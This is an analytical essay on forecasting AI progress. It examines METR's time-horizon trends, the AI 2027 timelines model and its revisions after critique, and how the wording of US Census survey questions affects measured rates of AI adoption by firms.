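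METR objects to fitting S-curves because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The disagreement about the inflection point is consistent with this. Ge and colleagues use the same instability to argue that nobody should be confident in the exponential. Both arguments are sound, because if we can't locate a ceiling from the data, we can't use the data to rule one out.

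Growth in time horizons could slow down or speed up. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might explain the faster growth since 2024, and that this could be a one-time boost. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on the January edition, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training accounts for a sizeable share of spending on compute. Limits on compute could slow growth too. But Kwa and colleagues also expected AI systems with horizons of tens of hours to automate a substantial part of AI research, which would speed up progress.

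### What data would separate the curves

Early data do little to distinguish an S-curve from an exponential with the same early growth. The S-curve is lower by the fraction h/K, where h is the horizon on the S-curve and K is its ceiling. When the horizon is at 10 per cent of its ceiling, the shortfall is 10 per cent. At half the ceiling, it is 50 per cent, which is still no more than a typical error in METR's estimates. Two doubling times later, the exponential would be at four times the ceiling and the S-curve at 80 per cent of it, a fivefold gap that is large enough for METR to detect.

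At a doubling time of four months, this means measuring leading models for at least eight months after the inflection. METR would need many tasks that are well above the current horizon and have measured human completion times, and it would have to use the same tasks throughout. If it replaced them partway through, a change in task difficulty could look like a change in growth, as partly happened in January 2026. Each forecaster would also have to publish a curve in advance and not revise it.

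### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Some of that evidence now exists. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. It projects forward using two doubling times from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, the main estimate of 212 days and an estimate of 104 days based on 2024 models. The table dates each model by when METR listed it, usually a little after its release, so the forecasts are slightly high.

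| Model | METR listed it in | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours, later 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 4.8 hours, later 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 10.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 4.1 hours | 18.2 hours | at least 16 hours |

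Forecasts from the seven-month trend were too low every time, and by May 2026 they were too low by a factor of at least four. The faster trend did much better, even though it was based on so few models that METR had little confidence in it. In 2025, METR had good reason to prefer the longer series, and relying on the shorter one was risky.

The slow trend still gave too low a forecast when it was restarted from a newer model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, puts the time horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026 if the 2019 to 2025 growth rate continues from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May of that year.

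METR cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with these tasks, so its result for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. A forecaster who enters it as an exact value will make growth appear to slow. A rise from 12 to exactly 16 hours in the 77 days between METR's listings of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would mean a doubling time of about 186 days, close to the old long-run rate. But the true horizon could have been 20 hours or 40, so the result is compatible with steady growth, acceleration or a mild slowdown. METR added no more models to its results page over the summer.

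### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

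If a working week is 40 hours, the faster of the two 2025 trends was again close. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a doubling time of 104 days gives almost exactly 40 hours at Astra's release in early September 2026. This agreement is partly luck, since METR measured the two models on different tasks and "about a working week" is a loose figure. Still, the time horizon showed no sign of levelling off by September 2026, although the model with two S-curves had projected that it would in the months after July. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes another 2.1 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would reach a working month in about April 2027.

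A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 88.6 days METR had estimated for growth since 2024. Some or all of the difference may come from the March correction, the new tasks or a different starting year, so it isn't enough to show that growth has slowed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) compares the update with an "original" doubling time of four months, but the 2025 paper gave seven months.

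METR also tested models on work that a computer can't easily score, and they did worse. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models perform worse on such work, but it would take repeated measurements to show that they improve at it more slowly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear goals or no feedback, yet improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones.

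A second source, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), repeatedly measures performance on real work. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the midpoints of these time ranges gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two data points for each month, but the horizon is far shorter than the working week reported for METR's tasks, while its growth is only moderately slower.

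In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He relies on the horizon at 80 per cent success, which he finds grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. The rough curves above also show slow growth in the 80 per cent horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But both figures are far shorter than any of the tasks used to calculate them, so OpenAI's results on tasks of less than two hours would be a better test of his claim.

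## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

METR's trend shows how fast time horizons are growing. To turn it into a date for a particular milestone, a forecaster also has to decide how long a time horizon the milestone requires and whether growth will speed up or slow down along the way. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, made the best-known attempt for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI systems could take over AI research and become superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

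The scenario's dates draw on a separate simulation, which Lifland and Jurkovic built with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch and described in *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The AI Futures Project revised, corrected and replaced the simulation within nine months.

### The target and the two methods

The simulation predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers using 5 per cent of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best research engineer. The system has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to choose which are worth running. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027.

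The first method, time-horizon extension, starts from the 80 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counts the doublings needed to reach the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The table lists the main inputs, with task lengths in working time (2,000 hours a year).

| Input | Central value | 80 per cent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none | METR's estimate |
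| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement between several measured trends |
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgement |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | Judgement |
| Shape of growth (Lifland) | 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% subexponential | none | Judgement |
| Change per doubling if superexponential | 10% shorter | none | Judgement |
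| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Judgement informed by price trends |
| Lead of unreleased models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Judgement |

Only the starting level comes directly from METR. For the required horizon, Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would have to complete real projects lasting six months. He then raised the figure to ten years on METR's tasks, because real work gives less feedback than a test and the people METR timed were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic thought that a horizon of one month might be enough to automate much of the work. Their central estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of 80.

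In each run, the program draws a value for every uncertain input and picks a growth curve according to the probabilities. It calculates how many months the target would take at the 2024 pace of progress, then simulates that progress day by day, with the pace rising as AI helps the researchers. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more compute for the other half, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast, overall progress would therefore become 5.5 times as fast. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of dates.

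Lifland put more weight on the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between these self-contained problems and the work of an AI company, such as handling enormous codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The gap for working without automatic feedback accounts for 6, 3 and 18.3 of those months, respectively.

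| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

The second column shows that the same model gives 2027 or 2032, depending on whose estimates it uses. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained why FutureSearch expected a later date than the other two forecasters.

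All the distributions have a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's version of the first method, the most likely year was 2026, the median was August 2027, and the 80 per cent interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. The scenario's year was therefore among the most likely, although the authors' overall medians were later. Many readers missed the distinction between the most likely years and the medians, and in November 2025 the group added a note about it to the website.

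### A growth curve that reaches infinity

Most of the later dispute concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the first n doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … + 0.9^(n−1)D = 10D · (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total time never exceeds 10D. If D is 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and a simulation that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in January 2029. If each doubling is instead shorter than the last by a fraction a, the limit is D/a.

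The next table applies the formula to Lifland's central values, changing one input at a time. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research tools, the extra time for cost and speed, and the lead of unreleased models.

| Input changed | Wait if exponential | Wait if superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 months | 37 months |
| Start at 7.5 minutes | 78 months | 38 months |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |
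| Required horizon of 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| First doubling takes 7 months | 114 months | 57 months |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | does not apply | 51 months |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | does not apply | 28 months |

On the exponential curve, every extra doubling adds 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the extra doublings come at the end, when they take almost no time, so cutting the starting level by a factor of 60 billion adds only eight months. The date depends mainly on the first doubling time and how quickly later doubling times shorten.

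### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, derived the same limit and objected to using a curve that behaves this way. A Reddit user had tested the nanosecond case in the model's code, and the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median, which also reflects the exponential runs, moved to 2035. titotal accepted that a curve that reaches infinity can be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for choosing this one.

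Lifland and Jurkovic had given several reasons for superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. This counts against superexponential growth, because if companies held older models longer before release, progress measured by release date looks faster than the actual progress inside the companies. The AI Futures Project later withdrew the argument. Another reason was that growth had been faster since 2024, but this could equally be a temporary boost or a new, faster exponential.

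The third reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. On the model's curve, the later doubling takes a little over a third less time. titotal doubted that the later doubling would be easier, because language models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

titotal also criticised the lack of any uncertainty about the starting level and the 10 per cent. As the table shows, the second omission matters far more in superexponential runs. A change from 10 to 5 per cent adds 14 months, while halving the starting level adds less than one. Yet the program varied the required horizon over four orders of magnitude and entered the 10 per cent as a single number.

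METR's 11 data points were not enough to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted them with two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, that were almost identical over the past. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six different interpretations of the same data gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

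Several complaints concerned differences between the text and the code. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, which put expert-level performance in 2026. The code instead used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand. titotal at first said the text omitted these ranges, but withdrew the accusation after finding them in a table. The fit also assumed a maximum score of about 2.0, with expert level set at 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never have reached that level.

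A widely shared graph on the website showed METR's data with a curve rising towards 2027. One of the scenario's authors called the curve AI 2027's prediction, but the simulation had not produced it. The caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier than the last, while the simulation used 10 per cent.

Finally, titotal ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that such tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

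### The coding error and the reply

The result for 2022 came from a real mistake. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the group's views as of early December 2025, explains it. In Lifland's central case, AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The program moved between these values at a constant percentage rate, so halfway through it used

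√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this with the extra speed only, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The correct halfway value is

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The intended version can't fall below 1, however far back it runs. The program overestimated how much AI would help in the period long before a superhuman coder arrived, so its dates were too early. Fixing the error moved the median about nine months later.

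The group also made improvements prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together with the corrections, these moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

The AI Futures Project also apologised for the graph, in which it had itself since found an error, and dropped RE-Bench from its next model. It agreed that many curves fit the data, but it stood by superexponential growth and said it should have given this a probability above 45 per cent.

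Its main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If finite compute and finite algorithmic progress can produce such an AI, growth in the time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. A second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learnt these for a one-year project can reuse them on a two-year project.

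The first argument is sound on its own terms, but it doesn't establish that doublings are already getting shorter at a time horizon of 15 minutes, or that each takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The group accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until much nearer the end, though it considers a sudden change unlikely. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating the relative difficulty of doublings before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is 7 per cent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30 per cent easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the model's curve rises too steeply for short tasks and not steeply enough for long ones. He found no better curve that was similarly simple and kept the old one.

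Measurements can't yet show whether the horizon is growing exponentially or superexponentially. For February 2026, the central exponential curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes and the superexponential curve about 78. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 70 minutes, with other reasonable analyses giving up to 90. By April 2027 the two curves will be much further apart, at about 10 and 38 hours.

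The AI Futures Project replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a weaker AI must be on an earlier and slower part of the curve. Halving the starting level to 7.5 minutes would delay the forecast by five months, because the next doubling would take that long. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay it by about 160 years.

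This answers the objection for AI that really is less capable, but it doesn't help with measurement error. If METR's method overstates every model's horizon by a factor of two, the growth rate is unaffected and the forecast needs only one more doubling at the end, which takes less than a month. A forecaster who trusts the superexponential curve can therefore almost ignore whether a model's horizon is 8 hours or 12, but has to defend the 10 per cent with very little data.

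### The case for publishing an imperfect model

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a model with neither a strong theory behind it nor a successful test against data. titotal declined to offer an alternative date and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming it will not transform the profession soon. The group thinks intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. It compares its work to war games, which armed forces run without expecting to predict a war. Publishing the model also showed readers where the dates came from and let critics look for mistakes.

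An outsider who tested the public code found the coding error within about two months, which supports the last point. The error also shows that the group did not do a basic check before publication, since it admits that running the program backwards would have revealed the problem. The group adds that the scenario went viral but the model did not. Few people can therefore have relied directly on the faulty program, but presumably few of the scenario's readers saw the model's wide ranges or the later corrections.

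### The revisions from May 2025 to April 2026

Lifland had already revised the model when titotal's critique appeared. The May 2025 update moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method. In their documentation, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the effect of each change.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
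|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth can begin partway through | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Higher central value for that share | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
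| New forecast of growth in compute | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10 per cent | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The effects do not add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months, partly because each was estimated from only 5,000 random runs. The largest effect comes from a decision to model the economics of research in more detail, and none depends on a new measurement of what AI can do. The update addressed titotal's objection about the fixed 10 per cent, but this barely changed the result, because adding a range around a central value shifts the median much less than changing the value itself.

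New data did affect Lifland's view of the doubling time, though he says it was not the main reason for the change. By December 2025 his median had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5 had come out in August with an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes, which implies one doubling every seven months since the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. In its reply, the group calculated a doubling time of about four months from the start of the simulation on 1 April, but it used an interval of 3.2 months. The dates are 4.2 months apart, so the correct figure is 5.3 months.

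On 31 December the group released a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model merges the two earlier methods and continues past the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is probably easier to reach than a superhuman coder, because its definition doesn't require 30 times the speed.

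The AI Futures Project says the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. It compares earlier medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder with a median of 2032 in the new model. It attributes most of the difference to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less of it to new evidence about AI. However, the 2027 and 2028 medians come from the April version. Measured from the corrected median of November 2029, the change is between two and three years.

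With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, from December 2028 to 2030, and 2030 now looked more accurate to him, so his own forecast moved less than the model's.

The replacement model kept the superexponential curve, with each doubling of the time horizon 8 per cent easier than the last in the median case. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the new model and found that the one controlling this effect could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that the definition of a time horizon was precise enough to estimate that parameter accurately.

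The required horizon is just as hard to establish. In the comments on the release post, one reader pointed out that Lifland required a horizon of 125 years for an automated coder. Another, a physicist, argued that an AI with a ten-year horizon would already outdo anything one programmer could achieve in a career, and that a one-month horizon might be enough. The physicist preferred an exponential trend with a lower requirement. The AI Futures Project called this a reasonable view and said users could enter it into the model.

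Two forecasters can disagree about both the growth curve and the target and still predict nearly the same date. With the April 2025 inputs, superexponential growth reaches 125 years of work after 40 months, and exponential growth reaches one month of work after 42 months.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts back towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, changed his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median moved partly because he had cut the required time horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at one doubling every four months, and superexponential growth would make the effect smaller. His median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the change must have had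 other causes. One plausible cause is METR's high estimate for Opus 4.6, published in February.

| Revision | What the median refers to | Before | After | Main type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, time-horizon method, Lifland | August 2027 | February 2029 | Judgement about the model's structure and inputs |
| By December 2025 | Same | February 2029 | November 2029 | Corrected error |
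| 31 December 2025 | Superhuman coder, old model and new | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 | New model, mostly judgement, with some new data |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo overall | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Judgement about the required horizon, probably with new data |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland overall | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Probably new data and judgement |

The first three rows are outputs of two different models, and the last two are personal forecasts of a different milestone. Plotting all these dates on one chart would therefore misleadingly show a single forecast that slipped by almost five years and then recovered about two of them. Lifland's overall median was 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and mid-2030 for an automated coder a year later. If an automated coder comes first, his forecast for a superhuman coder is still later than it was when *AI 2027* came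 out, even though the two medians are similar.

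## The US Census survey of AI use by firms and its change of question

A forecast of AI adoption starts from a count of users, which depends on who qualifies as a user. If that definition changes, new figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, as happened when the AI 2027 forecasts switched to a new milestone. The main source of figures on AI use by American firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In November 2025 the bureau changed one phrase in its question, and the share of firms that reported using AI rose from about 10 to 17 per cent.

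### How the survey works

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It divides them into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, reports about 20,000 responses to each survey in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses sent the questionnaire.

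The bureau weights the answers to compensate for different response rates across states, industries and three size classes. The weights won't remove the bias if, within one of these groups, firms that use AI are more willing to respond than firms that don't. A shop with three employees counts as much in the national figure as a company with 30,000.

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the share of businesses using AI at 3.7 per cent in the first result and about 10 per cent in late 2025. The share rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025.

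On 17 November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and administration. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3 per cent for the first survey with the new question.

The corporate-card company Ramp argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software company would not know how to answer the old question about "goods and services", and that the bureau was missing firms that used AI in finance, sales and customer service. But the bureau had deliberately chosen the narrow wording to capture substantial use. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, points out that a firm that needs AI to make its product and a firm that has only automated its customer service don't "use"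 AI in the same way. The old figures therefore measured a narrower kind of use and were not mistakes that needed correcting.

### Fitting a trend across the break

The table shows how ignoring the change of question affects a forecaster's estimate of the doubling time. The estimates use only the first and last figures of each period.

| Data used | First figure | Last figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
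| Old question | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, September 2025 | 16.7 months |
| New question | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 20.9 months |
| Both together | 3.7%, September 2023 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 13.5 months |

The combined trend rises faster than either part because it counts the jump between the two questions as growth, so the 13.5-month figure does not measure actual growth in firms' use of AI. Projected from October 2026, the combined trend has half of all firms using AI by November 2027, while the new series alone gives July 2028.

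A forecaster can't reliably repair the series by multiplying all the old figures by 1.7, because the proportion of users the old question missed varied between industries. Among five large industries that Allen compared, the change of question raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. If the right multiplier differs that much between industries, it probably also changed between 2023 and 2025 as firms found new uses for AI.

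The bureau could have measured the multiplier by asking similar firms both questions for a few surveys. But the two series have a six-week gap between them because a government shutdown stopped collection just before the change. The old series ends in early October 2025 and the new one starts in mid-November, so any real growth in those weeks is mixed up with the effect of the wording.

The change also removed the year-on-year comparison, the simplest check on whether growth is speeding up. The new series ended after 24 surveys, two short of the 26 that make up a full year. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October the bureau has asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was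 formerly called AI. The bureau also changed the examples in the question.

In the first survey after this second change, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI therefore rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. The timing suggests that the new name caused the extra uncertainty, but nobody has established this. In the newest release, which covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of firms answered yes.

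### A ratio borrowed from Europe

Before the Census Bureau reworded its question, researchers puzzled over why more than a third of American workers said they used AI when only 5 to 7 per cent of firms did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to estimate how much AI use the old question missed.

The European survey, which covers 32 countries, asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, about 21 per cent use it in production, compared with 35 per cent in marketing and sales. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production, and countries that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other.

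In the first quarter of 2025, about 7 per cent of American firms used AI in producing goods or services. Applying the European relationship to this figure gave a prediction that 34 per cent used it for some purpose. With the October figure of 10 per cent, the prediction rises to 45.4 per cent. The second prediction is fairer to compare with the new question's result of 17 per cent, because only about six weeks separate them. It was more than two and a half times that result. Assuming that the new wording would make no difference would have given a closer prediction of 10 per cent.

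The St. Louis Fed's economists considered two reasons for the gap. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the American figures makes little difference. The economists put more weight on the form of the question, since firms may recall more uses when shown a list of eight technologies than when asked a single general question. Two special supplements to the American survey asked more detailed questions and found higher rates.

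That explanation is plausible, but it may not be enough. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports on the second supplement, which ran from November 2025. In that supplement, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, and workers used it for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms. The higher figure is half the prediction.

The word "production" may also cover different uses in the two surveys. The European survey lists production as one of several purposes, so a firm that uses AI for marketing can tick marketing. The American survey had no such list, and a consultancy could reasonably have counted nearly all its work as producing services. In that case the American 10 per cent already included uses that European firms would have recorded under another heading, and applying the European ratio counted them again.

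A ratio from one source can be applied to another only if both sources measure both quantities in the same way. The close correlation among European countries is not evidence that they do, because those countries all use the same questionnaire. The test does support the St. Louis Fed's more modest claim that the narrow question had missed a lot of AI use.

### Why three surveys give 18, 41 and 78 per cent

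Much of the remaining difference between firms and workers comes from what each survey counts. Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Responses | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
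| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Share of the labour force at firms that use AI | 78% |

The measured rate of AI use depends on the unit counted. Suppose an economy has ten firms. One has 910 employees, of whom 90 use AI. The other nine have ten employees each and don't use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 9 per cent of workers use it, and 91 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it.

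The real American economy is similarly lopsided. The next table combines Allen's figures for firm size with the rates of AI use that Willison calculated from the six Census surveys up to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest class is approximate because Willison splits it into four groups, with rates between 21 and 24 per cent.

| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs |
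|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | about 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The average is about 23 per cent if every firm counts equally and about 34 per cent if each firm counts in proportion to its number of jobs. Bonney and colleagues made the same comparison directly with the supplement's data and got 18 and 32 per cent.

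Allen thinks the units and the mix of firms are probably the biggest cause of the spread between the surveys. Judging by the Census data, they explain less than half of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. Weighting by jobs closes 14 of the 60 points. Large firms are also far more common in the sample of executives than in the economy. But applying the Census rates in the table to that sample's mix of sizes gives only about 31 per cent, compared with the executives' own figure of 69 per cent when every firm is counted equally.

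Most of the gap must then come from the questions and the people who answer them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives chose from seven technologies, including robotics and the use of machine learning to process data. They may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but only 10 or 11 per cent of Census respondents said they didn't know, too few to explain the gap. Senior leaders may also feel some pressure to report that they use AI. They can also answer yes when AI has made little difference to their firm. Nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

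In the survey of workers, the result depends just as much on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. The survey found that 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35 per cent had used it in the previous week and only 12 per cent had used it every day.

Each survey can be sound for its own purpose. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the survey of individuals for the share of workers who use it, and the survey of executives as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. A forecaster who asks when "AI adoption" will reach 50 per cent could use any of the three. The executives' measure had already reached that level by November 2025. The share of workers using AI was rising by 9.7 percentage points a year, and at that rate would reach 50 per cent in late 2026. The Census figure has been rising by about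 eight points a year and would reach 50 per cent in late 2029, or in mid-2028 if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate.

The surveys agree much more on the direction of AI use than on its level. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025), an earlier Federal Reserve review, found estimates of the share of firms using AI ranging from 5 to about 40 per cent, but every source that had measured use over time showed rapid growth.

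### Reports in 2025 that adoption was falling

In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The chart showed a six-survey average, which for firms with at least 250 employees had peaked at around 14 per cent in July and then fallen to about 12 per cent.

Large firms supply about 2 per cent of the responses, or roughly 440 per survey. At a true rate of 13 per cent, a single survey would have a 90 per cent margin of error of about 2.6 points, and a six-survey average about 1.1 points, ignoring the weights. Chance alone might not produce a two-point fall. But the Census Bureau replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, around the time the fall began. A different set of firms could have lowered the average even if no company had stopped using AI, so the fall is poor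 evidence that firms changed their behaviour.

gaius_baltar's *Survey Shows Business AI Adoption Declining Despite Investor Expectations* quotes an estimate from the Census data that the "employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work" had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent. A Census figure weighted by employment gives the share of people whose employer uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. The survey of individuals measures the second share, which was 41 per cent in November 2025, after the fastest quarterly growth since the series began.

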